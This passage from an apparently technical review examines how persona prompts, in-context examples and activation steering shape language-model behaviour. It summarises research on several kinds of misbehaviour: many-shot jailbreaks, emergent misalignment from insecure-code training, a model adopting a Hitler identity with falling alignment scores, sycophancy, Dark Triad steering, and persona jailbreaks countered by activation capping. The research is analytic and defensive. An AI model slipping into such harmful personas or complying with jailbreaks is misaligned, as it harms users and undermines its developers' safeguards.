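The common shift could come from anything that all eight prompts share and the baseline lacks. Each prompt describes the model's identity and ends with "Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." Testing an unrelated persona in the same format would have shown how much of the shift these shared features cause. The averages may also mostly reflect large shifts in one or two models. At least six of the seven models shifted in the same direction in only 14 of the 80 cases, compared with about ten expected by chance.

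Subtracting one persona's shifts from those of its opposite would remove whatever they have in common. This can be done only roughly with the appendix data, because every set of shifts there is rescaled to the same overall size. If the real sizes were similar within each pair, the remaining differences still do not follow the human ones, with similarities between −0.61 and 0.07, so the main result still holds. However, the larger common shift could hide a small effect specific to each persona.

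### Length, style and the choice of replies

The scores use total log-probabilities, which favour short replies. The eight examples printed in *Value Portrait* range from 19 to 37 words. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average score was −162 for the highest-ranked value, benevolence, and −205 for the lowest, hedonism. If a typical reply has about 40 tokens, each token contributes between −4 and −5, so ten extra tokens would lower a reply's score by about as much as the gap between the two averages.

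However, length does not explain the low agreement with questionnaires. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with per-token averages, and the difference between the two kinds of agreement remained significant (p ≤ 0.016).

Length should matter less for the persona shifts, because the same reply appears with and without the persona, but it could still matter through style. GPT-4o wrote all the replies as brief, polished advice, such as "Consider using natural consequences of quitting instead of direct intervention". If a persona lowered the log-probability of such prose by 0.1 per token, a 50-token reply would lose 5 and a 30-token reply would lose 3. Values with shorter replies would then seem to rise relative to those with longer ones. The length check covered only the rankings, so it does not rule out this effect on the persona shifts.

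The test is also limited in what it can detect because GPT-4o wrote the replies in its own style. A persona over 80 might give warmer or blunter advice than the default Assistant, and in longer sentences, but the profile would show this only if it also changed the relative probabilities of those replies.

Song and colleagues checked that the prepared replies were plausible. For each question, they sampled ten replies from the model and ranked these and the five prepared replies by log-probability. The best prepared reply had a median rank of fourth out of 15. If all 15 had been equally plausible, it would typically have ranked second, so the best prepared reply was usually somewhat less likely than the model's own replies but not far outside their range. The other four could have been much less likely. If this ranking also used total log-probabilities, the prepared replies had an advantage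 because they were short.

The comparison between questionnaires and replies also changes both the questions and the way the answers are read. The model rates itself on the questionnaires, while the researcher reads log-probabilities for the replies. *Value Portrait* helps to separate these two changes because it had GPT-4o rate how similar the prepared replies were to its own thoughts. With a male persona, GPT-4o scored 0.51 higher on conformity than with a female one, whereas the human difference was 0.02. It also scored 0.58 higher on tradition, although men in the human data scored 0.11 lower than women.

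Self-ratings of these replies thus also failed to follow the human pattern for gender. GPT-4o was not one of the eight models, and its persona prompts were worded differently, but the result suggests that some of the mismatch comes from the replies rather than from the use of probabilities. When the prompt named a value instead of a demographic group, the ratings usually moved as intended. Prompts for universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction each raised the named value the most. The benevolence prompt, however, raised benevolence by only 0.11 and security by 1.08.

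A more sensitive test would use opposite trait prompts and pairs of replies to the same message. Suppose that a lonely user asks for advice, and that reply $a$ suggests phoning an old friend while reply $b$ suggests joining a club. The quantity of interest is

$$D = \big[\log P(a \mid \text{shy}) - \log P(b \mid \text{shy})\big] - \big[\log P(a \mid \text{outgoing}) - \log P(b \mid \text{outgoing})\big]$$

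Suppose the shy persona gives replies $a$ and $b$ log-probabilities of −12 and −15, and the outgoing persona gives them −14 and −13. Then $D = 3 - (-1) = 4$, so the ratio of $a$'s probability to $b$'s is $e^4$, or about 55, times as high under the shy persona as under the outgoing one. The length of the replies, the difficulty of the question and any effect that the two personas share all cancel out. The measure would still depend on the chosen replies, so it would need several pairs of replies that people judge to differ in shyness.

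Song and colleagues' persona experiment used only demographic prompts, and it covered values but not personality traits because the European survey has no Big Five questions. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about the effect of a prompt such as "You are shy".

### Trait prompts and behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested trait prompts on tasks that require the model to make a choice. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals.

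The researchers adapted the tasks from psychology and took five measures of behaviour:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- **Stereotyping:** the model matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names from different social groups.
- **Calibration:** the model answers factual questions and states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
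- **Self-consistency:** the model reviews its factual answers and states its confidence again.
- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma with no correct solution, then sees it again with a conflicting opinion from the user. The score shows whether it changes its answer to agree.

Before adding any trait prompts, Han and colleagues tested whether self-reported traits predicted behaviour. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that human research predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

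The 24% is well above the 5% that chance should produce, so the questionnaires may contain some information about behaviour. But a researcher who relied on human findings would be wrong about the direction almost half the time. The results were somewhat better for large models. Of all associations, significant or not, 64% were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the last figure was clearly above 50%.

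These figures are not directly comparable with those from human studies, which test whether people with different traits behave differently. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so the questionnaire scores varied only with the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. They also adjusted for the prompt and the temperature. Much of the remaining variation may be noise, and there is little reason to expect noise in a questionnaire to predict noise in a card game. When they analysed groups of models, where scores could also vary between models, they again found only scattered agreement with human patterns.

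The persona experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed the trait themselves. They gave the models a prompt for either agreeableness or self-regulation, written in one of three ways taken from earlier research. They then measured how well a questionnaire or task score could be used to tell whether the persona was present, where a coefficient of 0 means that the score is no help.

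| Persona | Score | Coefficient across the three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

All the coefficients for self-reports were significant, none of those for risk-taking were, and those for sycophancy were significant only for some wordings of the persona. The largest sycophancy coefficient, 0.32, means that models with and without the persona differed by about a third of a standard deviation. The agreeable persona may therefore have made the models slightly more sycophantic under some wordings, but this effect was far smaller than the change in their self-reports.

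The self-regulation prompt also affected more than self-reported self-regulation. Self-reported conscientiousness predicted whether the prompt was present even better than self-reported self-regulation did, with coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8. The coefficient for openness was negative, but this does not necessarily mean that the models called themselves less open, because each coefficient holds the other five trait scores constant.

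The weak effects on behaviour depend partly on the choice of tasks. Han and colleagues expected self-regulation to reduce risk-taking, as it tends to in people. But a self-controlled player might calculate the best number of cards to turn over, which could be more than the model's usual number. An agreeable person might respect a user's moral opinion without adopting it. The study did not include a persona such as "You love taking risks", which would have shown whether any personality prompt could change the number of cards turned over. Steering, which changes the model's activations instead of its prompt, is another way to test whether self-reported and actual risk-taking change together.

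The study also left out reasoning models, which might work out what their character would do before choosing a card. Larger models came somewhat closer to the human pattern, so the results for small models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Free text and benchmark scores

Other research has found that personality prompts do change what models write. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave Google's Flan-PaLM prompts describing different levels of each Big Five trait and had it write social media posts. They scored the posts with software that estimates people's personalities from their writing. These scores rose and fell with the model's questionnaire scores under the same prompts. Han and colleagues also cite evidence that people can often recognise which persona a model is playing.

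This is a real change in output, and the model wrote the text freely instead of choosing from prepared replies. But people often describe themselves in social media posts. A model told to be anxious can write that it is worried about tomorrow, much as it can agree with the statement "I worry a lot". The result is good evidence that a prompted trait carries over to personal writing, but weaker evidence that it changes advice, decisions or work on a task.

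Personality prompts can change whether a model answers benchmark questions correctly, as well as how it describes itself. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, found that prompts for low conscientiousness lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and worsened scores on tests of truthfulness, ethical judgement and sycophancy.

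It is less clear that these changes came from a personality. Descriptions of low conscientiousness typically use words such as "careless" and "irresponsible", which a model could treat as an instruction to make mistakes. The effect on behaviour is the same either way, and it matters to anyone who deploys such a persona. But a model can follow an instruction to be careless on a test without having a general disposition that would also affect, say, how it plans a holiday.

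The same explanation may fit other cases where personas changed behaviour. In *FinPersona-Bench*, for example, the financial agent's personas suggested fairly directly what to buy and sell. In *ANIMASK*, where the characters faced many kinds of decision, the persona only occasionally led to a different action. Prompts seem to change behaviour most when their words bear directly on the task. However, the studies used different models, personas and measures, and none tested this by varying how closely the persona relates to the task.

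The sycophancy results show how hard it is to predict behaviour from a trait's name. Human research links sycophancy to agreeableness, but the agreeable persona had little effect on whether models gave in to a user's moral opinion. In Fitz and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy changed with a prompt about conscientiousness. The two studies used different tests of sycophancy, so an effect on one kind may not extend to another.

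## The persona as the model's belief about who is speaking

To predict which behaviours a persona prompt will change, researchers need a theory of how the model uses the prompt. The leading theory is that the model treats it as evidence about who is speaking. Language models train on text from many kinds of writer, and they can predict the next word better if they infer which kind wrote the text. On this view, "You are shy" lowers the probability of "Yes" to the party question because shy people tend to say no, and it should also affect everything else that shy people do differently.

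The theory describes the model as having beliefs about who is speaking. A belief here is a probability implicit in the model's predictions, and the model need not be aware of it.

### A mixture of speakers

Let $c$ be a kind of speaker, $x$ the context and $y$ the answer. The theory treats the probability of an answer as an average over the possible speakers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)$$

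Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the model's belief, given the context, that the speaker is of kind $c$, and $p(y \mid c)$ is how often such a speaker gives the answer $y$. (Strictly, $p(y \mid c)$ also depends on the question.)

Suppose every speaker is either outgoing, and says "Yes" to the party question 90% of the time, or shy, and says it 10% of the time. The neutral probability of 0.60 implies a belief of 0.625 that the speaker is outgoing, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.60. When "You are shy" lowers the probability of "Yes" to 0.20, the implied belief falls to 0.125.

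By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$. With two kinds of speaker, $c$ and $c'$, taking the ratio of their probabilities removes the unknown constant, and taking the logarithm gives a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, the model's belief before it reads the context. The second is the evidence, which is positive if speaker $c$ is more likely than $c'$ to produce this context. If the context contains several independent pieces of evidence, this term is the sum of their values.

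In the example, the prompt lowers the odds that the speaker is outgoing from 5/3 to 1/7, so it provides evidence of −2.46 in log-odds. The log-odds of the answer "Yes" fall by only 1.79, because even shy speakers sometimes say "Yes". The shift in an answer's log-odds therefore equals the evidence only if each kind of speaker always gives the same answer.

The model's own answers also count as evidence about who is speaking. Without a persona prompt, a first answer of "Yes" raises the model's belief that the speaker is outgoing from 0.625 to 0.94. The probability of "Yes" to a second, equally revealing question then rises from 0.60 to 0.85, whereas after a first answer of "No" it falls to 0.225. A model that started with no particular persona could therefore acquire one from a few chance answers.

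*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applied an early version of this theory to truthfulness. Before the model began its answer, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could predict whether the answer would be true. The probe performed at chance when it used activations from the instruction, which was the same for every question, and best when it used activations from the end of the question. Fine-tuning on truthful answers also made the model more truthful on unrelated questions, as if it had learned what kind of speaker was answering.

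### Anthropic's persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, extends the theory to the training of AI assistants. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training then acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example gives more weight to personas that would give that response and less to others. This leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the context of a conversation, including any persona prompt, narrows further.

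Much of their evidence comes from models whose behaviour changed broadly after training on narrow material. One case is emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. In another, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. The only connection between the bird names and the number of states is that people who used those names lived when there were fewer states.

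If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. The theory explains this well. A helpful programmer and a malicious one would both write insecure code on request, so the code is little evidence of which one is writing.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so a model that stayed benign after learning to write it would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that much of the training code was too odd to look like carelessness. About a sixth of the examples inserted an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file.

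The author's reply is right about the direction of the change. If malicious programmers are more likely than others to write such code, seeing it should raise the probability of malice, even if carelessness remains the more likely explanation. But the theory didn't predict the size of the increase, and the critic reasonably asks for predictions made in advance. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

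Marks and colleagues also measured token probabilities directly. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped the text just before the result. When heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the side that led to its preferred task across 50 versions of the message, which varied the tasks and switched the sides of the coin. The same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%.

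The user was describing the coin flip in the unfinished text, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. The Assistant's preferences still affected the model's prediction of the flip. A simple version of the theory, in which the persona determines only what the Assistant says, can't explain this.

The essay leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the underlying model is a neutral simulator, and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might select whichever persona best serves a goal that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already an incomplete model of AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that the theory became less predictive during 2025,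 when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could in future.

Some of their evidence comes from the model's internal features. Features learned in pretraining, including ones that represent sarcasm or secrecy, often influence the Assistant too. They warn, however, that these reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in the theory's favour.

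### Belief dynamics

The theory also offers an explanation of many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On this view, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly such evidence accumulates.

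The researchers tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each one they used 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The persona-matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to answer "Yes" wouldn't be mistaken for the persona. They put up to 128 questions with persona-matching answers in the context, asked a new question, and measured the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For each number of example questions, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences.

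They also steered the models by adding a direction to the activations at the single layer where this worked best, using various positive and negative strengths. The direction was the difference between the average activations after persona-matching answers and after the opposite answers.

Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior. Their equation for the log-odds of the persona is

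$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the steering strength, and $b$ is the prior log-odds without steering. The remaining parameters set the effect of steering ($a$), the weight of the examples ($\gamma$) and how quickly further examples lose value ($\alpha$). The persona reaches a probability of 0.5 when the log-odds are zero, which gives the halfway point:

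$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This follows from the first equation as long as $am+b$ is negative. If $am+b$ is positive, the persona is more likely than not even without examples.

Suppose the prior log-odds are −4 and the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples ($\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$). The table shows the probability of the persona without steering and with steering that adds 2 to the log-odds.

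| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | +4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Steering moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 4. Equally strong steering in the opposite direction would move it to 36. The shift in log-odds is the same in every row, but it raises the probability by 38 percentage points at 16 examples and by less than 2 at 64. Near the halfway point, a small change in the examples or the steering can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

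The equation fitted the data closely. Bigelow and colleagues estimated its four parameters for each persona from 725 averages, covering 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. They tested the equation by repeatedly leaving out about three neighbouring strengths and predicting the missing results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. It was also 0.98 in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed fewer examples to adopt a persona. For traits that the smaller model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

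Strong steering, however, pushed the probability of a persona-matching answer towards 0.5, even after many examples. A larger shift in the prior should push this probability towards 0 or 1, so the equation holds only for moderate steering. In some other models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The paper uses inconsistent signs. One formula converts log-odds to a probability with $\sigma(\log o)$ and a later one with $\sigma(-\log o)$, where $o$ is the odds of the persona. With the usual sigmoid, the later formula would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate. An appendix defines $\sigma(\eta)$ as $1/(1+e^{\eta})$, which corrects the later formula but makes the earlier one wrong. The fitted equation is unaffected because it gives the log-odds directly.

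The exponent is a larger departure from Bayes' rule. If there are only two kinds of speaker and the examples are independent once the speaker is known, evidence should grow in proportion to $N$, so $\alpha$ should be zero. Bigelow and colleagues included the exponent because earlier studies had found diminishing returns from longer contexts, and they estimated its value from the data. A value above zero means the model learns less from the examples than an ideal observer would.

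Calling steering a change in the prior is also partly a matter of convention. Adding 2 to the log-odds has the same effect whether the 2 comes from the prior or from evidence. The results show that the effects of steering and examples add together, but not whether steering changes the prior or acts as evidence.

The same curve fits an experiment with a wider effect. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers. The model reached the halfway point for identifying as Hitler after about six facts. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53, although none of the facts described harmful behaviour.

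### Persona transmission through unrelated answers

If the model has a general belief about the speaker, it should be possible to pass that belief on through answers unrelated to the persona. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) tested this with nonsensical questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?"

The experiment used pairs of persona prompts. One told the model to behave well, and the other told it to misbehave in one area, such as medical or financial advice. After the model had given some advice, Radmard asked the nonsensical questions and recorded the log-odds of "Yes". The log-odds differed between the two personas often enough to help identify which one the model had been given.

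Radmard then chose the questions that best separated the personas and paired each question with the answer that was relatively more likely under one of the personas. Radmard put these pairs into a new context without the persona prompt or the earlier advice. The control used the same questions in the same order with random answers. To measure the effect, Radmard compared the average log-probabilities of good and bad advice that the model had written earlier.

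In Mistral Small 24B, bad advice was more likely after answers from a misbehaving persona than after random answers. The effect extended to other areas of advice. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes a drive for self-consistency, in which models adopt personas that match the behaviour already in their context.

The mixture theory explains how such weak clues could have a large effect. Suppose a bad adviser answers "Yes" to one of these questions with probability 0.6 and a good adviser with probability 0.4. A "Yes" then adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the log odds that the speaker is the bad adviser. Ten equally informative answers would add 4.05, enough to outweigh prior log odds of −4.

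This suggests that the nonsensical answers and the advice depend on the same belief about the speaker. If a prompt for bad financial advice only made certain words about money more likely, it shouldn't affect an answer about teaspoons, and it would be even stranger for that answer to affect medical advice in a new context.

The shared state could be narrower than a whole persona. Teaspoons don't whistle, so the question about them has a correct answer. A misbehaving persona may give more wrong answers, and a model may assign higher probability to wrong answers when its context already contains some. Choosing the most revealing questions and answers also made the effect easier to detect, so the result doesn't show how much information passes between ordinary answers.

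The other results fit the mixture theory less well. When Radmard removed the persona prompt but kept the bad advice before asking the nonsensical questions, the answers had the opposite effect in Mistral and made later advice safer. The theory would more naturally predict the original effect, because bad advice is evidence of a bad adviser. Radmard suggests that the model adopts a "defensive" persona when given unexplained bad advice, but an explanation that adds a new persona for each surprising result is hard to disprove. In Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every area.

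### Does the model perform the inference?

Bigelow and colleagues' equation is also an ordinary logistic regression, with steering strength and a power of the number of examples as its two predictors. It would fit any process that adds roughly constant amounts to the difference between the two answers' logits, whether or not the model represents possible speakers and weighs them against each other. *R$^2$A* (2026), which uses a similar formula for choosing and then acting out a persona, points out that the two steps need not be separate modules inside the model.

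The correlation of 0.98 measures only a limited kind of prediction. The steering strengths left out of the fit usually lay between strengths that were included, and the personas were the same. A new persona would need new parameters. The equation also describes averages over 100 sequences. An average probability of 0.5 could mean that the probability was about 0.5 in every sequence, or that the model fully adopted the persona in half of them and not at all in the rest.

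Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter requirement called the martingale property. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's present prediction must equal the average of its predictions after each possible next answer, weighted by the probability it gives each answer. The party example satisfies this requirement, because 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.225 = 0.60.

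In three experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They studied learning from datasets, not personas, and the mixture could still be a useful approximation to average behaviour. But the close fit of the belief equation doesn't answer their objection, because it doesn't show whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with each other.

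Another difficulty is circularity. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model's belief in a persona equals the probability of a persona-matching answer. They don't measure the belief in any other way, so the belief can't explain why the model gives those answers. The experiments by Berczi and colleagues and by Radmard are more informative because the clues about the speaker differ from the behaviour that changes.

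A better test would estimate the belief from one question and use it to predict the answer to another. In the party example, the implied belief in an outgoing speaker was 0.625 without the prompt "You are shy" and 0.125 with it. Suppose that outgoing people volunteer to lead a meeting 80% of the time and shy people 30%. Adding the prompt should then lower the probability of volunteering from 0.61 to 0.36. A clearly different result would count against this version of the theory. Song and colleagues found that demographic personas moved questionnaire answers and prepared replies in different directions, which suggests that one simple belief about the speaker isn't enough.

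### Written instructions and examples

The belief-dynamics study used examples of how a persona answers, whereas most persona prompts describe the persona. "You are shy" is somebody else's description of the speaker, not something shy people are especially likely to say. Its weight as evidence therefore depends on how often such descriptions matched the speaker in the training text. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, which could give the sentence an effect beyond its weight as evidence.

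Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a persona's behaviour from a description instead of examples. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin's responses in German.

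A written description can still have a stronger or weaker effect than a set of examples. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a probe to score how true the model internally represented statements to be. They compared false claims that the character would have believed with false claims that the character would have rejected. A detailed system prompt raised the first group's scores relative to the second's by 0.86, while 32 biographical facts raised them by 0.46. The system prompt also described the character's manner and the limits of their knowledge, so it differed from the facts in content as well as form.

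Even under the system prompt, the model's internal representation of truth changed little overall. This is compatible with the mixture theory, because a model can predict what Darwin would say without representing his claims as true.

The same description can also have different effects in different models. Zhou and colleagues used the persona effects measured in one model to predict those in another. The median score was 0.47, where 0 is no better than predicting no effect and 1 is perfect. Their predictions were better, scoring 0.62 to 0.79, when they scaled the effects measured in the same model before post-training. The weight of a persona description as evidence about who is speaking therefore varies between models, and researchers need to measure it in each one.

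Researchers could test whether a written instruction acts as independent evidence by combining it with different numbers of examples, which Bigelow and colleagues did not try. If it does, it should shift the log-odds by the same amount however many examples follow it. With prior log-odds of −4 and evidence from the examples equal to the square root of $N$, an instruction worth +3 would move the halfway point from 16 examples to 1. The shift may instead shrink as examples accumulate, since combined identity cues can have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In that case, adding the two effects would overstate how strongly the model adopts the persona.

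## Persona information inside the model, and whether the answer depends on it

If a language model forms a belief about who is speaking, its activations must contain some trace of that belief. Finding persona information in the activations is fairly easy, but showing that the answer depends on it is much harder. A good deal of the published evidence supports only the claim that the information is present.

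### What a probe can show

To build a probe (a simple classifier) for shyness, a researcher runs the model on many texts with a shy persona and many with an outgoing one. From each run they save the activation $h$ at one layer and one position, then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{shy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for the shy runs and low for the outgoing ones. The product $w\cdot h$ is a single number that measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$.

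A linear probe can easily reach high accuracy. The word "shy" is in the prompt, and attention will probably carry a trace of it to any later position, where the probe can detect it. An activation also has thousands of components, so a linear probe can nearly always separate a hundred training examples perfectly, even with random labels. A convincing probe has to work on prompts it was not fitted to, preferably ones that describe shy behaviour without using the word.

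Even a perfect probe leaves open whether the answer depends on $w$. The last layer gives the simplest case. Leaving out a rescaling step, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" there are $d\cdot h$, where $d$ is the difference between the output weights for the two words. A researcher can remove the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, by subtracting the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w, \qquad d\cdot h' = d\cdot h - (w\cdot h)(w\cdot d)$$

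The direction shifts the log-odds by the change in $w\cdot h$ times $w\cdot d$, but the probe's accuracy depends only on $w\cdot h$. In the party example, the shy persona lowered the log-odds of "Yes" by 1.79. Suppose it also moves $w\cdot h$ from 0 to 3 in every run, which makes the probe perfect, but $w\cdot d$ is only −0.1. The direction then contributes 3 × −0.1 = −0.3 to the shift. Removing the direction would undo 17% of the persona's effect and raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.20 to 0.25.

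In earlier layers this formula isn't enough, because later blocks can turn the component along $w$ into something that affects the answer. The researcher has to remove that component and run the rest of the model to see whether the answer changes.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a recipe for finding trait directions in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Other researchers have since adopted it. For *Persona Matters* (2026), they wrote two opposing system prompts for each trait and had a model answer 20 questions under both. GPT-4.1-mini graded the replies, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both coherence and the intended trait. The persona vector at layer $l$ is the difference between two averages:

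$$v_l = \operatorname{mean}_{r \in D^+} \bar h_l(r) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{r \in D^-} \bar h_l(r)$$

$D^+$ and $D^-$ are the replies that show the trait and its opposite, and $\bar h_l(r)$ is the activation averaged over the tokens of reply $r$. The vector can serve as a probe, by measuring how far new activations lie along it, or as a direction for steering the model.

The average includes the reply, so the vector $v_l$ also reflects the words in it. Shy replies contain more apologies and outgoing replies contain more invitations, and $v_l$ includes the model's processing of those words. A high value may therefore mean that the model has already written something shy, rather than that an internal state is about to make it do so.

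The choice of layer needs similar care. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested each steering vector at one layer after another and chose, for each trait, the layer where steering expressed the trait most strongly while coherence stayed at 50 or above. This finds where adding the vector works best, which may not be where a persona prompt has its effect.

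It is also unclear how general the vectors are. Researchers usually extract them from the default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differs when the model is already playing another persona, and that these differences are associated with how well probes and steering work. A shyness probe built on the Assistant may therefore be least reliable when the model is most immersed in another persona. For some traits, the extraction method finds no usable direction. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of two open models, a vector from a related fine-tuned model could still supply the missing direction, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that the model lacks the trait.

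Steering can also reproduce the gap between self-description and behaviour. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) tested internal features for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, found by two methods, contrastive and semantic. Both kinds of feature raised the model's self-reported scores. At the highest steering strength, the contrastive features raised self-report from 2.56 to 3.31 and a score for behaviour in new scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15. The semantic features did not detectably raise the behavioural score, which if anything fell (p = 0.071). A feature that changes a model's self-description may therefore not explain its behaviour.

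### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied a similar method to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They chose 275 roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts for each. They asked 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model discarded replies that were out of character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get role vectors. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

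Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, along which a set of vectors varies most. Although there were many characters, just 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The leading component had fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

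The default Assistant sat 3% of this component's range from one end, and somewhere in the middle on the other nine leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors in which the model was fully in character.

The leading components were nearly the same in Gemma before and after post-training, which fits the theory that models learn characters during pretraining. However, the earlier version was given replies generated by the post-trained version, so some of the similarity may come from the text itself.

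Steering shows that behaviour depends to some extent on the axis. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. When steered further, the models often wrote mystical or theatrical prose, whatever role they had been given.

Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when the model strayed. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as a minimum value, activation capping changes an activation by the rule

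$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the rule adds 2 to an activation at 3 along the axis and leaves one at 6 unchanged. The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks that give the model a persona willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time. Capping several neighbouring layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat too high.

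The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant, but gives little information about which character it has moved towards. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved Qwen about equally far along the axis, but Qwen gave more harmful answers afterwards as the demon. Across all roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers on the next turn was only 0.39 to 0.52. With the prompt "You are shy", the axis might show that the model is playing a character but not that the character is shy.

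The axis results also bear on drift in long conversations. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply. The models had no system prompt, so the drift can't be explained by a prompt losing its influence. It seems to have come from the user's latest message, although that message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

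In *Social Priors* (2026), descriptions of AI users changed how much a model trusted and cooperated, and also moved its activations along many persona directions. The study used the published vectors for Qwen to test whether movement along the Assistant Axis caused the change in cooperation. If it did, capping the axis should have reduced the difference in expected transfers between descriptions, but capping increased it from 1.766 to 2.263. Persona changes, at least along this axis, therefore did not explain the effect. *Social Priors* cautions that capping does not remove every persona change and itself alters the transfers.

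### Directions for the Big Five

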